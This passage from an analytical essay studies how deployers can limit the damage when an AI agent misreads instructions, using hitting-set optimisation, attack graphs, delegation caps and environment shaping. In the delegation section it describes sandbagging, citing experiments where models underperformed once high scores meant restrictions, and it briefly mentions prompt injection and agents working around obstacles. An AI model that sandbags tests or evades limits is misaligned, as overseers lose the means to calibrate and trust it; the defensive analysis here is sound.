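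The greedy method's loss is never more than *H*(*d*) times the smallest possible loss, where *d* is the largest number of misreadings that any one restriction stops and *H*(*d*) = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*d*. In the example, *d* is 4, so the factor is about 2.1. If *d* were 100, the factor would be about 5.2.

Integer programming finds the best set and proves it is the best. Each restriction gets a variable *x* that equals 1 if the deployer uses it and 0 otherwise, and each misreading gives a constraint. For the backups, the constraint is *x*₁ + *x*₂ + *x*₆ ≥ 1. The solver first allows fractional values, which makes the problem easy to solve and gives a lower bound on the loss. It then splits the problem into cases, such as *x*₂ = 0 and *x*₂ = 1, and discards any case whose lower bound is at least the loss of the best set found so far. This can take very long in the worst case, but solvers often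 handle problems of this form with hundreds of restrictions, so most deployers will find it harder to get the table right than to solve it.

### When the budget is too small

Suppose the company will accept a loss of at most 10. No sufficient set of restrictions stays within that limit, because protecting the backups causes a loss of at least 12. The deployer then has to decide which misreadings to leave unprevented.

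| Tasks lost per 100 | Restrictions | Still exposed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | all four |
| 2 | recoverable deletion | backups, traffic |
| 10 | recoverable deletion, no routing changes | backups |
| 12 | staging credentials only | wrong staging database |
| 14 | staging credentials only, recoverable deletion | none |

With a budget of 10, recoverable deletion and the rule against routing changes leave only the backups exposed. If every misreading counts equally, the set at 12 is worse than the set at 10, because it also leaves one misreading possible and uses more of the budget. But losing the backups permanently is probably much worse than losing a staging copy, so the company may well prefer the set at 12.

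A table like this is more useful to a decision-maker than a single answer. *Optimal security hardening over a probabilistic attack graph* (2022) presents the same kind of information for an industrial control system, as a curve showing the best sets of security controls at different costs. It counts inconvenience to users, such as downtime and added complexity, separately from money spent.

The deployer can also ask whether the last few tasks are worth giving up. In the earlier invented example, a clean-up was worth 10 and a disastrous deletion did 1,000 worth of damage. If wiping the backups is equally disastrous, going from 10 lost tasks in every 100 to 14 gives up 4 more tasks, worth 40 in total. That is worthwhile if the agent would otherwise wipe the backups more than about once in 2,500 tasks.

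### Overlapping losses

The calculations so far add up the losses from each restriction, which overcounts when two restrictions block the same task. Some restrictions in the table must overlap this way, because the six losses add up to 112 tasks out of 100. Read-only mode, for example, presumably blocks every task that needs the delete tool.

A more accurate method records which tasks each restriction blocks and counts each blocked task once, which can change the answer. Suppose all five tasks blocked by the exact-name rule involve production, where staging credentials already block them. Adding the exact-name rule to staging credentials then blocks no further tasks, so the total is 12. If the two tasks blocked by recoverable deletion are in staging, the original choice still blocks 14. An integer program can count each blocked task once by using an extra variable for each task, which equals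 1 if any chosen restriction blocks that task.

Combining restrictions can also reduce usefulness by more than the sum of their separate effects. If the assistant can copy a table with either the backup tool or the query tool, it can still do the task when one is removed, but not when both are. A deployer who tests restrictions one at a time will miss this.

In *PRISM*, Luo, Shen and colleagues (2026) measure such effects by experiment. They remove tools from an agent in a sandbox, run the task again and see whether it still succeeds. A tool's necessity is how much removing it lowers the chance of success, given the other tools available. Because they can't test every combination, they train a model on 512 runs for each of three sets of tasks and use it to predict the rest. Its predictions of whether a tool was necessary were correct 88.7% of the time. They aim to limit the damage from prompt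 injection, but this way of measuring lost work doesn't depend on an attacker. One weakness is that the training favours predictions in which extra tools never lower the chance of success, while a real agent may do worse with extra tools because they give it more ways to go wrong.

Restrictions can also share setup costs. *Time-efficient and cost-effective network hardening using attack graphs* (Albanese, Jajodia and Noel, 2012) points out that patching many systems may cost nearly the same as patching one. Similarly, a deployer who has built a sandbox for one agent can probably reuse most of it for the next.

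### Attack graphs

A deployer who lists misreadings by hand will think mostly of single bad actions, but harm can also come from a sequence of actions that each look acceptable. Network security researchers map such sequences in an attack graph, a diagram of every route an intruder could take to a goal, such as administrator rights on an important machine. Their work concerns deliberate attackers, but the same kind of diagram can show how an agent's permitted actions might lead to a deleted database.

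In *Minimization and Reliability Analyses of Attack Graphs*, Jha, Sheyner and Wing (2002) generated these graphs automatically with a model checker, a program that explores every state a modelled system can reach. In one route through their example network, the intruder breaks into one machine, makes a second machine trust it, logs in there and then gains full control. Each defensive measure removes one or more kinds of step. A set of measures is sufficient if it blocks every route to the intruder's goal, which is easy to check by removing the blocked steps and seeing whether the goal is still reachable.

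Finding the smallest sufficient set is much harder. Jha and colleagues proved that it is NP-complete by showing that it amounts to a hitting-set problem in which each route is a set of steps. A compact graph can contain exponentially many routes, so even listing them may be impractical. When Jha and colleagues added two machines, four kinds of attack and some other features to their small example, the graph grew to 5,948 nodes and 68,364 edges. They also gave a greedy method, but it minimises the number of steps removed and ignores what is lost by removing each one. A method of that kind would immediately choose read-only mode for the database assistant.

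*Efficient Minimum-Cost Network Hardening via Exploit Dependency Graphs* (Noel, Jajodia and colleagues, 2003) shifted the analysis to what a defender controls, by selecting changes to the conditions that hold before an attack begins. The method suits a deployer, who can change the agent's credentials and tools in advance but can't choose its later steps.

The main benefit of this research for deployers is a systematic way to build the list of restrictions. For example, a model checker could find that an assistant that can't delete the production database could still direct customers to an empty staging database. But it can only find routes to harm that involve actions and effects someone has included in the model.

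A deployer also may not need to cut every route, because an agent that has misread an instruction isn't searching for one left open. Jha and colleagues offer a second analysis that fits accidents better. It treats the graph as a Markov decision process, assigns probabilities to steps where data exist, and calculates how likely the harmful outcome is. A deployer could then leave a very unlikely route open if closing it would block a lot of useful work.

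*SPEAR* (2025) also allows a less strict goal than cutting every route, which is to make the intruder's easiest route harder. This might work fairly well against misreadings, since an agent is less likely to do harm by accident if the harm takes five steps instead of one. But agents sometimes work around obstacles, so lengthening a route protects less than cutting it.

### Permissions that are harmful only in combination

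If the assistant can delete the production database but not its backups, the company can restore the data. If it can delete only the backups, the live data survives. Someone who reviews these permissions one at a time might reasonably approve each of them, but together they allow a single misreading to destroy the data for good.

Spera (2026) formalizes this in *Safety is Non-Compositional*. A set of capabilities is safe if no sequence of steps leads from it to a forbidden outcome. Removing capabilities from a safe set always leaves it safe, but combining two safe sets may produce an unsafe one. An unsafe set is minimal if removing any one member makes it safe. The deployer must therefore remove at least one member of each minimal unsafe set, which is another hitting-set problem.

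Spera states that checking whether a given set is a minimal unsafe set is coNP-complete, which would make the check very hard for large systems. This seems to be a mistake, because the paper's own algorithm can quickly test whether the set is unsafe and whether removing any one member makes it safe. The hard part is finding all the minimal unsafe sets, because there can be exponentially many.

Spera examined 900 recorded runs from two public collections and found that 42.6% included a capability that depended on several others together. This doesn't measure how often such combinations cause harm, but it suggests that reviewing permissions one by one will often miss how an agent combines them.

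### Permissions that combine across agents

Suppose the assistant has only staging credentials but can add requests to a maintenance queue, and a second agent with full rights over production carries them out. If the assistant misreads "the old database" and puts the wrong name in the queue, the second agent may delete the production database. Staging credentials no longer prevent the harm from that misreading, so the deployer's table is wrong.

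Parisel (2026), in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, proposes a way to check for such cases. The deployer first arranges the company's resources in a tree, with divisions at the top, departments below them and individual resources at the bottom. The distance between two different resources is

*F* × 2^−(2*D* + 1)

where *D* is the depth of the lowest branch that contains both, counting the top of the tree as 0, and *F* rises from 1 to 2 with the sensitivity of the resources. Before the adjustment for sensitivity, resources in different divisions are 1/2 apart, and resources in different departments of one division are 1/8 apart.

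The deployer then draws an arrow from one agent to another if the first can write something that the second reads, or if the two can exchange messages. The arrow counts only if the distance between the resources involved reaches a threshold the deployer sets. An agent's "effective autonomy" is its own permissions plus those of every agent it can reach by following arrows.

A system passes if it meets three conditions:

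- No agent's effective autonomy spans more than a fixed distance.
- The deployer has explicitly allowed every arrow.
- No two agents form a pattern that Parisel calls collusion, though it requires no intent. In one such pattern, an agent can influence the decision that grants it access.

If the system fails, the deployer changes the permissions, the workflow or the policy settings and checks again.

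In Parisel's worked example, one agent decides whether to release something to another after reading evidence that the other agent wrote. Both agents stay within the distance limit, so each would pass an individual check, but together they fail the third condition.

The method would help a deployer find rows missing from the table. It is less helpful for choosing between restrictions, because it doesn't count the useful tasks each change would block. Parisel demonstrates it only on an invented company. It also has two gaps that matter for misreadings. Reading a database and deleting it count as the same distance, zero, because both concern one resource. And the threshold can hide influence between agents that work close together. In Parisel's example, a real channel within one department falls below the threshold and gets no arrow. The method could easily miss influence between the assistant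 and the maintenance agent in the same way.

### Misreadings missing from the list

A sufficient set protects only against the misreadings on the list. Suppose the deployer forgot to list the possibility that the assistant might overwrite rows in the wrong staging database. Recoverable deletion doesn't help because the assistant deletes nothing, and staging credentials permit the change, so the set with the lowest total, 14, fails. Staging credentials with exact names, which total 17, would have prevented this.

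This weakness is inherent in the method. Minimising loss doesn't reward blocking anything that isn't on the list, so the solver tends to choose narrow restrictions that offer little extra protection. When two sets have nearly the same loss, the deployer has good reason to choose the broader one. Requiring two restrictions against every misreading would also help if one of them fails, but in the original example this would raise the loss from 14 to 52.

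Another approach is an allowlist, which names what the agent may change and forbids changes to everything else, including anything the deployer forgot. The agent may then be unable to do much until somebody extends the list.

### Asking which side effects matter

*Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2018) studies how to extend such a list with few questions. The agent works in a Markov decision process whose states consist of separate features, such as whether a door is open or a carpet is clean. It may change free features, may not change locked ones, and treats unknown ones as locked until the user says otherwise.

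In one example, a robot has to turn off a switch in another room. The quickest route crosses a carpet and dirties it. On slower routes, the robot opens a door and moves one of two boxes. On the slowest, it opens the door and walks around the boxes. The room also has a third box and another closed door, but the best route never disturbs them, whatever the user permits, so the robot has no reason to ask about them. The algorithm finds the features worth asking about by working out the best plan under different assumptions about which features the user lets the robot change.

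If the robot may ask about only a few features, it chooses the question with the smallest maximum regret. A question's maximum regret is the most that another question of the same size could have improved the resulting plan, across all the preferences the user might have. In 1,500 simulated trials with ten carpets, this method found the same questions as an exhaustive search in less time. A simpler greedy method did nearly as well when questions covered very few features but fell behind as they covered more.

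The 2018 method starts from a safe plan and looks for a better one. *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2020) covers the case where the agent has no safe plan at the start. The agent has to find one, or prove that none exists, with as few questions as possible on average.

This also leads to hitting sets, but here each set contains the features that one plan for the task needs permission to change. The task is impossible if every plan needs to change at least one locked feature. Suppose one plan changes features A and B, and another changes A and C. The chance that the user permits a change is 50% for A and 60% each for B and C. Asking first about B, which the user is more likely to permit, takes 2.24 questions on average. Asking first about A takes only 1.7, because both plans need A and a refusal rules them both out. The database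 assistant could likewise ask whether it may delete anything before it asks about particular tables.

In simulations with 10 to 14 carpets, two quick methods based on this idea needed almost as few questions as the best possible strategy. With 14 carpets, the best strategy took about 41 seconds to compute each question.

A deployer can use the same reasoning to design restrictions, by asking users only about permissions that could change which restrictions to choose. Using it inside a working agent is riskier, because both papers assume that the agent knows exactly what its actions will change and that the user's answer about one feature gives no information about the others. The first assumption fails if an agent mistakes production for staging. The agent may get permission to delete a staging database and then delete the production one, so production still needs a lock outside the model.

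## How much freedom should an agent have when its understanding is in doubt?

Some restrictions on an agent are either on or off, such as a rule against deleting production databases, while others are a matter of degree, such as how many records it may delete or how much money it may spend. Economists have studied limits of the second kind since Holmström's *On the Theory of Delegation* (1980). They call the party who sets the limit the principal and the party who acts the agent. Giving the agent freedom is useful because it knows something the principal does not, but risky because it would choose somewhat differently from the principal. In the basic theory, the principal cannot pay the agent to choose better and can only decide which actions to permit.

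A deployer is in much the same position, except that the theory is about agents with interests of their own, while an agent that misreads an instruction may have exactly the same goals as the user.

### The best cap for a biased agent

Suppose the database assistant has to delete stale records from a large table. The right share to delete is θ, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The assistant can inspect the records and learn θ, but the deployer cannot. The assistant is overeager and prefers to delete θ + *b*, where *b* is a fixed bias. (A share above 1 means also deleting records outside the table.) If it deletes a share *a*, the loss is (*a* − θ)², so doubling the error quadruples the loss.

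With full freedom, the assistant always overshoots by *b*, and the loss is *b*². If the deployer fixes the share at 0.5 whatever the records show, the average loss is 1/12.

A cap is a compromise between the two. Suppose the assistant may delete at most a share *k*, where *k* is at least *b*. When θ is below *k* − *b*, the cap makes no difference and the loss is *b*². When θ is higher, the assistant deletes exactly *k* and the loss is (*k* − θ)². The average loss is therefore

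*L*(*k*) = *b*²(*k* − *b*) + ∫ (*k* − θ)² dθ, with the integral running from *k* − *b* to 1

which simplifies to *b*²*k* + (1 − *k*)³/3 − 2*b*³/3. Its slope is *b*² − (1 − *k*)², which is zero at *k* = 1 − *b*. That is the best cap as long as *b* is at most 1/2, and it brings the loss down to *b*² − 4*b*³/3.

This also follows without calculus. Whenever the cap binds, the assistant deletes the same share regardless of θ, so the cap should equal the average θ in those cases. With a bias of 0.25 and a cap of 0.75, the cap binds when θ is above 0.5, and those values average 0.75.

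| Rule, with *b* = 0.25 | Average loss | Worst loss |
|---|---|---|
| Full freedom | 0.0625 | 0.0625 |
| Cap at 1 | 0.0521 | 0.0625 |
| Cap at 0.75 | 0.0417 | 0.0625 |
| Fixed share of 0.5 | 0.0833 | 0.2500 |

The cap at 1 forbids only actions that are never right, but it still achieves half of the best cap's improvement, and the same is true for any bias up to 1/2. To get the other half, the deployer has to forbid shares between 0.75 and 1, which the job sometimes requires.

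The best cap falls as the bias grows, reaching 0.5 at *b* = 1/2. An assistant with that bias wants to delete at least 0.5 whatever it finds, so under this cap it always deletes exactly 0.5. At that bias or above, the deployer gains nothing by letting the assistant choose the share, and could fix it in advance without asking the assistant to look at the records.

A deployer who compares only full freedom with a fixed action will switch to the fixed action too early. Full freedom becomes worse than the fixed action once the bias passes about 0.29. But at a bias of 0.4, a cap of 0.6 still has a lower average loss than the fixed action, 0.075 compared with 0.083.

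### When the bias or the capability is unknown

A deployer rarely knows how biased an agent is. Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, extend the standard case to an AI agent whose bias is uncertain in size but never negative. The best cap is then

1 − √E[*b*²]

where E[*b*²] is the average squared bias, provided that no possible bias exceeds this cap. Suppose the assistant is equally likely to have no bias or a bias of 0.5. The average bias is still 0.25, but the best cap falls from 0.75 to about 0.65. Doubt about the agent is thus a reason for a tighter limit even if the deployer's best guess about its bias stays the same. The cap is also worth more here. It brings the average loss from 0.125 down to 0.054, whereas with full freedom the assistant would do worse than a fixed share.

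Bergemann and colleagues prove that, under the same conditions, offering several sets of permissions and letting each agent choose never beats a single cap. The most biased agents want the loosest limits, but the principal wants them to have the tightest.

They also study agents of unknown capability, where a less capable agent cannot carry out the larger actions. The principal tests each agent and then sets its cap. An agent can deliberately do badly on the test, which researchers call sandbagging, but it cannot do better than its ability allows. If a low score led to a higher cap, capable agents would aim for one. The cap therefore has to stay the same or rise as the score rises.

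Testing then helps if more capable agents are less biased, because the principal can give them more freedom and do as well as if it had known each agent's capability from the start. If more capable agents are more biased, testing adds nothing and the principal should use one cap for all agents. The tests on misreading give little reason to assume that more capable agents are less biased, since Jones and colleagues found harmful wordings for the stronger of two Claude models at least as often as for the weaker one.

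These results rest on the strong assumptions that the principal knows exactly how bias varies with capability and that every agent knows θ perfectly. The sandbagging problem also arises only if the agent anticipates how its score will affect its permissions. Bergemann and colleagues cite experiments in which models underperformed after learning that a high score would lead to restrictions. But if an agent makes only honest mistakes and doesn't game the test, the deployer can use the score, even to give a stronger agent a tighter cap.

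### Without reliable probabilities

The calculations so far treat every θ as equally likely. But a deployer with a new agent and a new kind of task may have no idea which situations will come up most. *Delegation without Priors* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) keeps the upward bias *b* but assumes nothing about how likely each θ is. It looks for the rule with the smallest maximum regret, where regret is how much worse the result is than if the principal had known θ. In this model, regret equals the loss.

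If the principal has to choose one fixed set of permitted actions, full freedom is optimal for a bias up to 1/2, and a fixed action of 1/2 is optimal above that. The table shows that the cap at 0.75 also has the same worst loss as full freedom, 0.0625, because the assistant is never more than 0.25 away from the right share in either direction. A deployer who dislikes relying on probabilities can therefore use the standard cap without increasing the worst loss. A tighter cap would increase it, because the assistant would fall more than 0.25 short when θ is 1.

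The principal can guarantee a lower expected loss by choosing the permissions at random. With a bias of 1/2, any fixed rule has a worst-case loss of at least 0.25. Suppose instead that, with probability 1/3, the principal allows only the action 1/4, and otherwise allows any action from 1/2 to 1. The restrictive set does well when θ is low and the permissive one does well when θ is high, so the worst-case expected loss falls to 0.1875.

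The best random rule always permits one low default action, forbids a gap of actions just above it, and usually permits a range beyond the gap whose ends vary at random. The gap prevents a biased agent from always taking a small step up. Because the agent can only take a large step, it stays at the default unless θ is high enough to justify moving. He and colleagues compare this to a manager who keeps investment at a routine level unless the case for a major expansion is strong. The rule remains optimal if the principal knows only an upper limit on the bias.

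Randomising an agent's permissions is probably not worthwhile for most deployers. At a bias of 0.25 it lowers the worst loss only from 0.0625 to 0.0594, and it would make the agent's failures harder to reproduce. At a bias of 0.5 it lowers the worst loss by about a third, but an agent that biased has little useful freedom anyway. The default with a gap is more practical, though it depends on the agent recognising when a large step is justified.

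### The trilemma of guardrails

Users adapt to restrictions too. If a company cuts every budget request by a fifth, people soon learn to ask for more. Dube (2026), in *When Is Delegated Play Truthful?*, analyses this for software that acts on a person's description of what they want, such as an automated bidder in an advertising auction or a language model. The user can steer the software only to actions that some description would produce. Dube calls these actions reachable, and assumes that exactly one of them is best for the user. A guardrail in this model changes the software's choice to another reachable action and never adds new ones. It can have three properties:

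- It is binding if an honest description does not lead to the best action.
- It is truthful if no other description gets the user a better result than the honest one.
- It is capability-preserving if some description still leads to the best action.

A guardrail cannot rule out the best action under an honest description, allow it under some other description, and still make honesty optimal, because the user would do better with the other description. For example, suppose the best bid in an auction is half of what the item is worth to the user, but a guardrail limits bids to 40% of the stated worth. The user can get the best bid by overstating the worth by 25%.

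Dube also shows that a designer can trade the value lost to the guardrail against the gain from a misleading description, but can't always eliminate both. If the honest description leads to an action at least δ worse than the best one, the two add up to at least δ.

That split depends partly on where the restriction is applied. If the software picks the best action within the limits, users still do best by being honest, though some results may be unavailable. If a filter changes the software's choice afterwards, and users can still get the best action by rewording the request, they have a reason to do so. Suppose the database assistant may delete any server that the user describes as staging. A user in a hurry will soon describe other servers that way. If the assistant's account has no deletion rights, users gain nothing from a false description, but nobody can use the assistant to delete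 a production server, even for a good reason.

Dube had 25 language models from five providers bid in a simulated auction, then reduced their bids with a cap that the models hadn't seen. Overstating the item's worth was profitable with every model. It was still profitable with five of them under a payment rule that makes honesty optimal when there is no cap, and the best overstatement under that rule averaged 54%. Dube found the profitable descriptions by trying 25 stated values on each model. No users took part, so the test confirms that the incentive exists but doesn't show how often people would act on it.

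The theorem follows almost directly from the definitions, so it is mainly useful as a prompt for deployers to ask which property a restriction gives up. It is also less troubling for misreadings than it sounds. A restriction that blocks only actions the user never wants has no downside when the agent has understood the request. When the agent has misread the request and the restriction stops it, the user may get a better result by rewording, but here that could just mean giving the database's exact name, which causes a small delay and makes the instruction clearer. The main danger is that users learn a phrase that turns the restriction off and start using it every time.

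### Can removing actions make an agent more careful?

In the standard case, the agent already knows θ. A real agent often has to learn it, for example by checking whether any service still connects to the old database. A restriction can change how much the agent checks, and economists have reached seemingly opposite conclusions about whether a principal can benefit from this effect.

*The Economics of Clear Advice and Extreme Options* (Szalay, 2005) shows that removing some of an agent's possible actions can help even when the agent and the principal agree completely on which outcomes are better. The actions to remove are the intermediate ones, which are the best choice for an agent that knows little. Without them, the agent has to take a clear position, so it has more reason to investigate.

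In an invented example, the old database is equally likely to be obsolete or in use. Deleting it is worth 1 if it is obsolete, keeping it is worth 1 if it is in use, and the wrong choice is worth 0. Archiving it is worth 0.7 either way. Checking reveals the truth but takes effort, which lowers the agent's result by 0.4 and doesn't affect the principal's. If the agent is allowed to archive, it does so without checking, because 0.7 is more than the 0.6 it would get by checking. If the principal forbids archiving, the agent checks, because 0.6 is more than the 0.5 it can expect from a guess. Forbidding archiving therefore raises the principal's result from 0.7 to 1.

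Ilinov, Matveenko and colleagues (2022) reach the opposite result in *Optimally Biased Expertise*. In their model, the principal can do no better than to permit every action, as long as both sides start with the same beliefs. Each action is right in exactly one situation, so there is no safe middle option to remove. Banning the action most likely to be right would make the agent investigate more, but it would also rule out the correct choice in the most likely situation. They find that the principal does better by choosing an agent with more doubt. With two possible situations, a principal who is 90% sure should ideally pick an agent who is 75% sure, because that agent will investigate more.

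*Making Information More Valuable* (Whitmeyer, 2026) gives a more general argument against removing actions. Suppose an agent has a finite list of actions, and each is the best choice under some belief. Removing some of them cannot make information more valuable to the agent across all starting beliefs and all kinds of evidence. The agent also can no longer take a removed action when it would be the right one.

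Whitmeyer explains why this doesn't contradict Szalay. In Szalay's model, the principal knows the agent's starting belief and how it gathers information, and can use that knowledge to choose which options to remove. The invented example depends on the same knowledge. If checking takes effort worth 0.6 instead of 0.4, the agent without an archive option guesses instead of checking, and the principal's result falls from 0.7 to 0.5.

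Deployers seldom know this much about an AI agent. The middle options, such as archiving or a dry run, are also usually the ones that limit the damage. An agent that has misread an instruction may not notice that there is anything to check. In UnderSpecBench, agents facing the vaguest targets still acted in most runs, and usually on the wrong object. So forbidding safe middle options in the hope of making an agent more careful seems unwise.

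### Honest misreadings

The standard case describes an overeager agent fairly well, since such an agent reliably goes too far in one direction, but honest mistakes can go either way. Suppose the assistant is as likely to delete 0.25 too little as 0.25 too much. The best cap is still 0.75, but it gives half the benefit because it does nothing when the assistant deletes too little. To get the full benefit, the deployer also needs a minimum of 0.25. Limits on what an agent may do rarely include a minimum, so they protect less well when errors can go either way.

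A misreading may also be rare and unrelated to the right answer. Suppose the assistant misreads the task with probability *p* and deletes a share picked at random between 0 and 1, but otherwise deletes exactly the right share. The same calculation then gives a best cap of 1/(1 + *p*). If the assistant misreads one task in a hundred, the best cap is about 0.99, which barely restricts it.

That answer treats deleting too much and deleting too little as equally bad, which is rarely true when the data can't be restored. If deleting too much counts a thousand times as heavily, the best cap falls from 0.99 to about 0.27. When misreadings are rare, the best cap therefore depends heavily on how much worse one error is than the other. A deployer who uses the formula 1 − *b* without considering this could set the cap far too high.

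Another difference is that the agent may not know it is wrong. A gap above a default action works because the agent departs from the default only when it sees a strong reason to. An agent that has confidently misread the instruction sees such a reason, so the gap doesn't stop it.

Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, start from a case closer to honest misreading, in which both sides want the same things but the agent's beliefs may be wrong. A principal "totally trusts" an agent if, for every option and every amount, learning that the agent expects the option to be worth at least that amount would lead the principal to expect at least that amount too. An overconfident agent fails this condition. Earlier work that they cite proved that a principal should be willing to hand over every possible decision if and only if the principal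 totally trusts the agent.

An agent can be trusted with some decisions even when its beliefs are inaccurate. In an example from Herrmann and colleagues, an agent puts the chance of rain at 60% when it is certain to rain and at 40% when it is certain to stay dry. These estimates are badly off, but a principal who has no idea whether it will rain loses nothing by letting the agent decide on bets about rain, and often gains. Herrmann and colleagues add that an agent that can do more also faces different problems, so a good record with a few tools may not carry over to a larger set.

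Deployers can apply this by judging the agent separately for each kind of action, based only on the times it proposes that action. Take the earlier invented values, where a correct clean-up is worth 10 and a disastrous deletion loses 1,000, and count a blocked action as 0. Allowing the agent to delete production databases is then worthwhile only if more than 99% of its proposals to do so are right. For a staging table, where a mistake might lose 20, it would be enough for more than two-thirds to be right.

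An agent's overall accuracy can be a very misleading guide to how much freedom it should have. Suppose one task in a thousand calls for deleting a production database, and the agent misreads one in a hundred of the others as calling for it. The agent understands about 99% of its tasks correctly, but it proposes about ten mistaken deletions for every justified one, so only about 9% of the deletions it proposes are justified.

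## Can the environment be changed so that a misreading does little harm?

A cap or a ban limits what an agent can choose to do. A deployer can also leave the choice open and change its consequences, for example by making deletions recoverable. Since the late 2000s, researchers in automated planning have studied how to choose changes to an agent's surroundings, mostly with simulated robots. Software has a large advantage over these robots because a computer can save a copy of almost anything before an agent changes it.

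### Environment design

*A General Approach to Environment Design with One Agent* (Zhang, Chen and Parkes, 2009) considers a designer who wants to influence an agent's decisions but cannot redesign the agent and can make only limited changes to its environment. A deployer who rents a model from another company is in much the same position. If the designer knows the agent's preferences and abilities, the task is to find the allowed change that leads to the best decision for the designer. To be safe, the designer assumes that an agent with several equally good options will take the one the designer likes least.

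Usually the designer doesn't know the agent that well and has to learn by trial. The designer starts with a list of possible descriptions of the agent, picks one that fits everything observed so far, and changes the environment in a way that would work if that description were true. If the agent still doesn't behave well enough, the designer can cross that description off the list. With 20 descriptions, results scored from 0 to 100 and a tolerance of one point, this takes at most 27 trials.

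That guarantee holds only if the agent always decides the same way. A language model may respond differently to the same instruction on different runs, so one good run doesn't show that a change works. A deployer would need to repeat each trial, preferably on a copy of the system.

### Revealing a wrong goal early

In *Goal Recognition Design*, Keren, Gal and Karpas (2014) changed environments so that an observer could tell sooner what an agent was trying to do. Their measure, worst-case distinctiveness, is the most steps an agent can take along a best route to one goal while still on a best route to another. In their example, airport passengers head for either the domestic or the international gates, and can walk four steps before having to turn towards one of them. One well-placed barrier makes the destination clear from the first step without lengthening either route.

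The method removes actions only if the best plan for every goal stays as short as before. It lowers the measure as far as this condition allows, with as few removals as possible. In tests on four kinds of planning problem, it found an improvement in 9% to 47% of problems, depending on the kind. Some restrictions therefore reveal the goal without lengthening the best plans, but a deployer can't count on finding one.

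If the database assistant uses one login for both staging and production, its first steps look the same whichever database it is going to clean up. With a separate login for each, an engineer who expected work on staging could notice the production login before the agent deletes anything. This only helps if someone is watching and knows which database the user meant. Keren and colleagues also assume that the agent follows an optimal plan, but an agent that improvises around an obstacle may not. The later paper *Generalising Planning Environment Redesign* extends this kind of search to any measure the designer chooses, which could include the harm from a misreading.

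### Environment shaping

*Mitigating Negative Side Effects via Environment Shaping* (Saisubramanian and Zilberstein, 2021) offers the closest match to the deployer's problem. In its framework, an agent called the actor plans how to do its task without any information about its side effects. A designer, usually the user, makes small changes to the environment to reduce those effects. In the main example, a robot pushes a box across a room by the quickest route, which crosses a rug and dirties it. The designer can cover the rug with a protective sheet without having to give the robot a reason.

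Two numbers set the terms. The actor's slack, *δ*, is the most task performance that the designer will give up, compared with the best possible in the original environment. The designer's tolerance, *τ*, is the amount of harm that the designer will accept. The utility of a change *ω* to the environment *E* is the harm it avoids minus its cost:

*U*(*ω*) = *N*(*E*) − *N*(*E* with *ω*) − *C*(*ω*)

Here *N* is the penalty for side effects under the actor's current plan, and *C* is the cost of making the change, in the same units. The search then runs as follows:

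1. The actor works out its best plan in the original environment and gives the designer some sample runs.
2. The designer estimates the harm from those runs and stops if it is within *τ*.
3. Otherwise, the designer picks the untried change with the highest utility. If making no change scores highest, the search stops.
4. The actor plans again with the change in place. If it can no longer do the task within the slack *δ*, the designer discards the change. If it can, it supplies new sample runs.
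5. The designer goes back to step 2, until the harm is within *τ* or there are no changes left to try. If nothing was good enough, the designer keeps the version with the least harm.

A designer with a long list of possible changes can start by shortening it. If two changes would lead to nearly the same environment, the designer can drop the more expensive one.

In this invented example, the database assistant's mistaken deletions do harm worth 40 a month. Removing the delete tool would prevent all of that harm and cost 1 to set up, so its utility is 39. Recoverable deletion would reduce the harm to 4 and cost 6, so its utility is 30. The designer tries removing the tool first, but the assistant then loses 30 tasks in every 100, as in the earlier cost table. The slack is 10 tasks, so the designer discards this change and tries recoverable deletion, which loses only 2. If the tolerance for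 remaining harm is 5, the search ends there.

The search does not count lost tasks within the slack, so in this example a change that lost 9 tasks and had a utility of 31 would have beaten recoverable deletion. A deployer can correct this by adding the value of the lost tasks to the cost of each change. The search also tests each change separately against the original environment, so a combination, such as staging credentials with recoverable deletion, needs its own entry on the list.

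### Changes that work whatever the agent does

Saisubramanian and Zilberstein call a change admissible if the actor can still do the task within the slack and the harm is no greater than before. They call it proper if it also brings the harm within the tolerance. The search always gives an admissible result but not always a proper one, because the list may contain no change that works, or the ones that work may not be worth making.

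A change is policy-preserving if the actor keeps the same plan. This is guaranteed when the change affects only features that the plan doesn't depend on. A change is robust if the harm stays within the tolerance under every plan the actor could follow within the slack. Moving the rug away from the robot's usual path is policy-preserving, but a robot that took another path could still dirty it. Covering the rug is both policy-preserving and robust.

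Robustness, meaning that a safeguard works whatever the agent does, matters most for misreadings, because an agent that has misread an instruction won't follow the plan the deployer expected. Storing production data on a server the assistant rarely visits protects the data only while the assistant stays away from that server, whereas making every deletion recoverable limits the harm wherever the assistant deletes something. An agent that knows it can undo a deletion may delete more freely, but results from UnderSpecBench suggest this effect would be small, as agents there hardly changed their behaviour when the wording implied higher stakes.

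### Would people make the changes, and do they work?

Saisubramanian and Zilberstein surveyed people about two hypothetical systems, a household robot and a self-driving car, and analysed 180 valid responses for each. For the robot, 74.45% of respondents were willing to lay down a protective sheet. For the car, 92.5% were willing to install a sensor that detects potholes and limits the car's speed. In each case, a little over 60% of those willing would also pay for the item ($10 for the sheet, $50 for the sensor), which is roughly half of all respondents. These answers may not carry over to setting up a recoverable store for a company's databases, which is a different kind of job.

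The two researchers then simulated both kinds of system. In the box-pushing simulation, the designer chose from 24 changes, such as removing the rug or moving a vase into a corner. Five sample runs were enough to find a change that avoided the side effects without altering the robot's plan. Evaluating only three dissimilar changes worked about as well as evaluating all 24.

For comparison, a person disapproved individual actions, which the robot then avoided. This did no better than leaving the robot alone, because the robot could replace a disapproved action with one that was just as bad. Disapproval helped more when the robot learned to predict which other actions the person would dislike, but changing the environment still worked better. A deployer who blocks one deletion command at a time will probably have a similar problem, because the agent could use another command that does the same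 damage.

The driving simulation had up to 300 cars on roads with potholes. Filling a pothole carried a penalty of 2, the same as one fast drive through a shallow pothole, so filling it reduced the total penalty if more than one car would hit it. Likewise, when AI agents share an environment, the harm avoided adds up across all of them, but the deployer makes the change only once. More slack also reduced the harm in these tests, because it allowed changes that slowed the cars down.

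### When the side effects are serious

The framework assumes that side effects are "undesirable but not safety-critical", so the task takes priority over avoiding harm, and the robot keeps working even if no change to the environment brings the harm within the tolerance. This assumption is reasonable when the harm is a dirty rug, but not when an agent could damage a production database.

For serious harms, a deployer should put the limit on harm first, as in the earlier search for a sufficient set of restrictions. If no change to the environment keeps harm within the limit, the deployer shouldn't give the agent the task.

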